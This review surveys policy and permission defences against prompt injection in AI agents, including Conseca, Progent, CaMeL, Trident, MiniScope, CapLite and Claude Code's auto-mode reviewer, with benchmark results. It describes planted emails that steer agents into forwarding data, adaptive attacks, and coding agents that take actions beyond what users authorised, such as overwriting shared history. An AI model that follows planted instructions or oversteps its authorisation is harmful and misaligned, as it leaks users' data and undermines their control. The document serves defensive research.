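| Send the payroll file to Dana | Allowed | Refused |
| Send the March report to Dana ten times | Allowed | Allowed |

The fixed list doesn't block sending a file to the stranger or sending the payroll file, because both calls use a tool that the task needs. A dispatcher like `ops-gate` could do better by checking recipients against a staff list and files against a list of documents. But with 40 colleagues and 300 files, it would always permit 12,000 combinations, including sending the payroll file to Dana, while the policy permits only one.

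The user's request doesn't include Dana's address or the name of the file. Something else has to supply both, and a mistake, such as choosing the wrong Dana when there are two, produces a policy that permits the wrong email.

### Writing the policy before the agent starts

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) had a language model write the whole policy in advance. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the request, tool descriptions, and "trusted context", meaning information the developer believes an attacker can't change. In their prototype, this context included email addresses and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files. The model could therefore find Dana's address and the March report without reading anything a stranger had written.

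For each tool, the policy gives whether the agent may use it, a regular expression for the arguments, and a reason in plain English. In a sample policy for answering urgent work email, the reason given is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the regular expression matches any address at the company's domain. The code enforces the regular expression, so someone who read only the reason would approve a looser rule than they thought. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reason and the regular expression agree.

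Conseca's developers tested it on 20 file and email tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that blocked only deletions, and none under one that blocked every change.

The security test used a single planted email with a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, or with the fixed policy against deletions, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the task was to "perform the tasks in urgent emails". This is encouraging, but one email isn't enough to estimate an attack success rate. The main runtime overhead is an extra model call per request to write the policy.

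Conseca can't predict what a task will require if the details are in something the agent hasn't read yet. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to do whatever a manager asks for in an email.

### Changing the policy during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy based only on the request and revises it as the agent learns more. For the March report, the first policy might allow only the two searches. Once they return an address and a file, a model proposes a rule that allows sending that file to that address.

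The model can't put such a rule into force by itself. If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the two. Here the new rule adds a call, so it needs approval. If the first policy had allowed email to anyone, narrowing it to Dana would not have needed approval. Planted text may still lead the model to propose a bad rule, but the solver detects that the rule expands the policy.

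On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. In these runs, the software approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. Using the first policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

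Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed those updates and the first policy, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would know to reject an attacker's address.

They report no running costs, and others have measured higher attack success rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo and found that 24 of 629 attacks succeeded, or 3.8%. The agent completed 59 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

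Progent checks an agent's tool calls before they reach the tools. One version runs as a separate proxy and can't check calls to tools built into the agent, whereas a forced command applies to every use of the key.

### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) records the origin of every value the agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the design.

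CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the March report it might be:

```python
dana = find_contact("Dana")
report = find_file("March report")
send_email(to=dana.email, file=report)
```

The second model reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. The program can call it to extract a fact and store the answer in a variable. Planted text can change that answer but can't add a line to the program.

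Even when the program is protected, an attacker can tamper with the data it uses. Suppose the user had said, "Send the March report to the address in Dana's last email." The second model would have to get the address from that email, and if someone had forged it, the correct program would send the report to a stranger. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, which accepts an address from the company's contacts but not one that the second model took from an email. The code can also refuse if Dana isn't among the people allowed to read the report. A sandbox that permits email has no such check, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, so an agent inside it could still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

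In the *SecureClaw* rerun, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, about half as many as Progent. It also takes more work to set up. The first model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so someone must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this a modest, one-time job.

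CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, against rules about order such as "get approval before disconnecting a machine". If the program breaks a rule, the first model receives a description of the problem and can try again.

### When the email decides what to do

*Trident* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside data. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to outside data. A request to finish the pending jobs in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the email's sender and subject but not the actions to take. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything open, so no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote. The March report is close to the first kind.

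Trident is designed for requests like the buffet. It uses three models: a planner that never reads untrusted text, a reader that reads that text but has no permissions, and a third model that writes the policy from the user's request and an administrator's rules. The planner can query the reader, but any answer the planner reads must come from a fixed set, such as yes or no. If three files might be the March report, the reader can name one of them or none. The planner can also put text from the reader, such as a draft reply, in an email without reading it.

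Ordinary code counts how much the planner learns this way. A choice among k answers counts as log₂ k bits, so choosing one of three files or none counts as two bits. The code also adds one bit whenever hidden data might determine whether a step succeeds. If the limits are β bits for answers and σ bits for successes and failures, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different runs of the agent. The designers checked the proof of this bound by computer.

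The bound is less reassuring in practice. The median run on the harder tasks used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for successes and failures, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow about 17 million different runs, and a single run can do harm if the policy permits the harmful action. In the tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything, so the protection came from the sealed text, the policy and user approval.

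Trident's policies can also limit how many times an action is allowed. A rule can permit one email to Dana and refuse a second, which the simple policy for the March report could not do.

Its designers compared it with other systems on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, their own set of 45 tasks. In 43 of these, part of the plan depends on the text that contains the attack. The results below are for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted.

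| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Approval requests per attacked AgentDojo run | Cost per AgentDojo run | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | None | $0.012 | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | None | $0.034 | 9.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 1.27 | $0.028 | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.55 | $0.119 | 54.2% |

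CaMeL did badly on ReplanInject because it finishes writing its program before the email is read. In 574 of 1,215 runs, its checks blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data.

Trident did best there, but it cost about ten times as much as an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 68.1% of runs without a defence and 4.1% with Trident. On the 18 tasks where the text determines which actions to take, however, Trident completed only 22% to 41% under attack, depending on the model. On the three "do what this email says" tasks, 14% to 28% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

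### The smallest set of scopes

Services such as Gmail accept OAuth scopes, not rules about a single file and recipient. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out the narrowest scopes for a task and asks the user to grant them.

The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. This is harder to translate into scopes than it sounds, because several scopes may cover the same call. In Google Calendar, more than one scope covers 24 of the 37 calls. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, equal to the number of different calls it permits, and a variable x that is 1 if it chooses the scope and 0 if not. It then minimises

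Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. A standard solver finds the answer, with no language model involved. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and adds them only to calls that the granted scopes cover.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When leading commercial models chose the scopes instead, they found the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time, and each request spanning several applications cost about $0.063 more. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope had to prompt the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

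The MiniScope paper does not measure attack success or the share of tasks completed. MiniScope isn't meant to stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, which is a large exception for the March report. A scope for sending email covers any recipient and any attachment, so MiniScope would miss both an email to the stranger and an attached payroll file. It would catch an attempt to delete email if the scope for sending didn't include deletion.

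Which set of permissions is "smallest" also depends on the weight given to each permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. For example, an agent could email a report or share a link to it, and neither permission includes the other. A formula can pick one, but the user may care about a difference that the formula leaves out.

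*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authorising an operation together with its values, so that a service would receive permission to send a particular file to a particular person. In its tests, which included AgentDojo, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. The strength of this result depends on the permissions always being right, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that splitting a request into permissions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may produce permissions that are too broad.

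### Attacks the tests left out

Most of these results come from attacks written in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated attacks that adapt to the defence, and a significant share of them succeeded against most defences that had stopped the fixed attacks. Defences that rely on a model's judgement during the task were generally more vulnerable. Progent and Trident held up fairly well against the adaptive attacks that their own designers tried. The most effective of these raised the attack success rate against Trident on ReplanInject to 10.0% when every request was approved.

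Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, or one that changes only what the agent tells the user. Trident can't stop misleading summaries either. Its guarantee also doesn't cover secrecy, since even accepting a meeting reveals to the sender that the user is free.

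The benchmarks also test only for danger from planted text, so they don't measure how often a policy prevents an agent's own mistakes, such as those in Anthropic's log. A policy that allows sending only the March report, and only to Dana, would stop an agent from sending payroll data by mistake. But if the model that wrote the policy had made the same mistake about the file, the policy would let the agent send the payroll data.

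### Who turns the request into rules

If a model writes the policy, the code will enforce any misreading the model puts into it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested this in *CapLite* with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, each writing its own defences. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, but also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. Larger models did not reliably write better policies.

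Leading models do better, but they still make both kinds of mistake. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which these models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access five defences left open and found that the amount varied between runs on identical input. So an owner who has checked one policy for "send the March report to Dana" can't assume that the next policy for that request will be the same.

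A person can write better rules, but the work grows with every task. If reading and correcting a policy takes one minute, an agent that does 200 tasks a day needs more than three hours of someone's time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that grants access to a file for one step and then withdraws it. But the system starts from a contract that someone still has to write for each task.

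With CapLite, nobody has to write a policy for the task. Fixed rules sort each tool's arguments by name and type, and any argument that determines whom or what an action affects must match something the user typed. In 13,935 attacked AgentDojo runs across the 15 models, no attack succeeded, compared with 16.7% without a defence. Agents with CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, while undefended agents used 28,000, but without an attack they completed only 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. For the March report, CapLite would stop and ask, because the user typed "Dana" and not her address.

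With Trident, an administrator instead writes templates once, such as "one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file", and a model selects the ones a task needs. Code fills in the account from the vendor records, so neither the model nor the email can supply a different one. This seems most practical for an organisation whose tasks differ only in their details. The shop could have a template for sending one report to one member of staff, and sending the March report would only require the names of the report and the recipient.

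### Approving by habit

Nearly all these systems fall back on asking a person, who mostly approves. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are for safe commands.

A test with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells an automatic alternative. But neither fact easily explains why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

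Trident's designers calculate that at most 0.6% of attacks on ReplanInject would succeed if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's action. But Anthropic's testers approved more than eight in ten dangerous commands. For users like them, the success rates with every request approved, up to 4.8% depending on the model, are more realistic. In those runs, only 6% to 9% of Trident's requests showed the attacker's action, so a user would get used to approving legitimate requests.

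Users are much more critical of plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may just dislike the proposed design, but it still makes sense to ask them to approve a short policy at the start, while they are thinking about the task, instead of twenty separate calls later. Most people can decide whether to allow "one email, to this address, with this file".

### A second model as reviewer

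Anthropic began making auto mode, Claude Code's automatic review of actions, the default in August 2026. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reasons about them.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it took one user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

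Later results were better. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a separate test, none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

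The reviewer is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) reports much worse figures. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Stronger models and more context didn't reliably help, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools returned. No reviewer could have worked out those rules from what it was given, and neither could a model writing a policy from the same request.

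When the researchers stated the rules explicitly and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action. For the March report, the user could write, "Email /reports/march-2026.pdf to dana@shop.example once, and send nothing else." This instruction takes a few seconds longer to type, but it already contains most of the policy.
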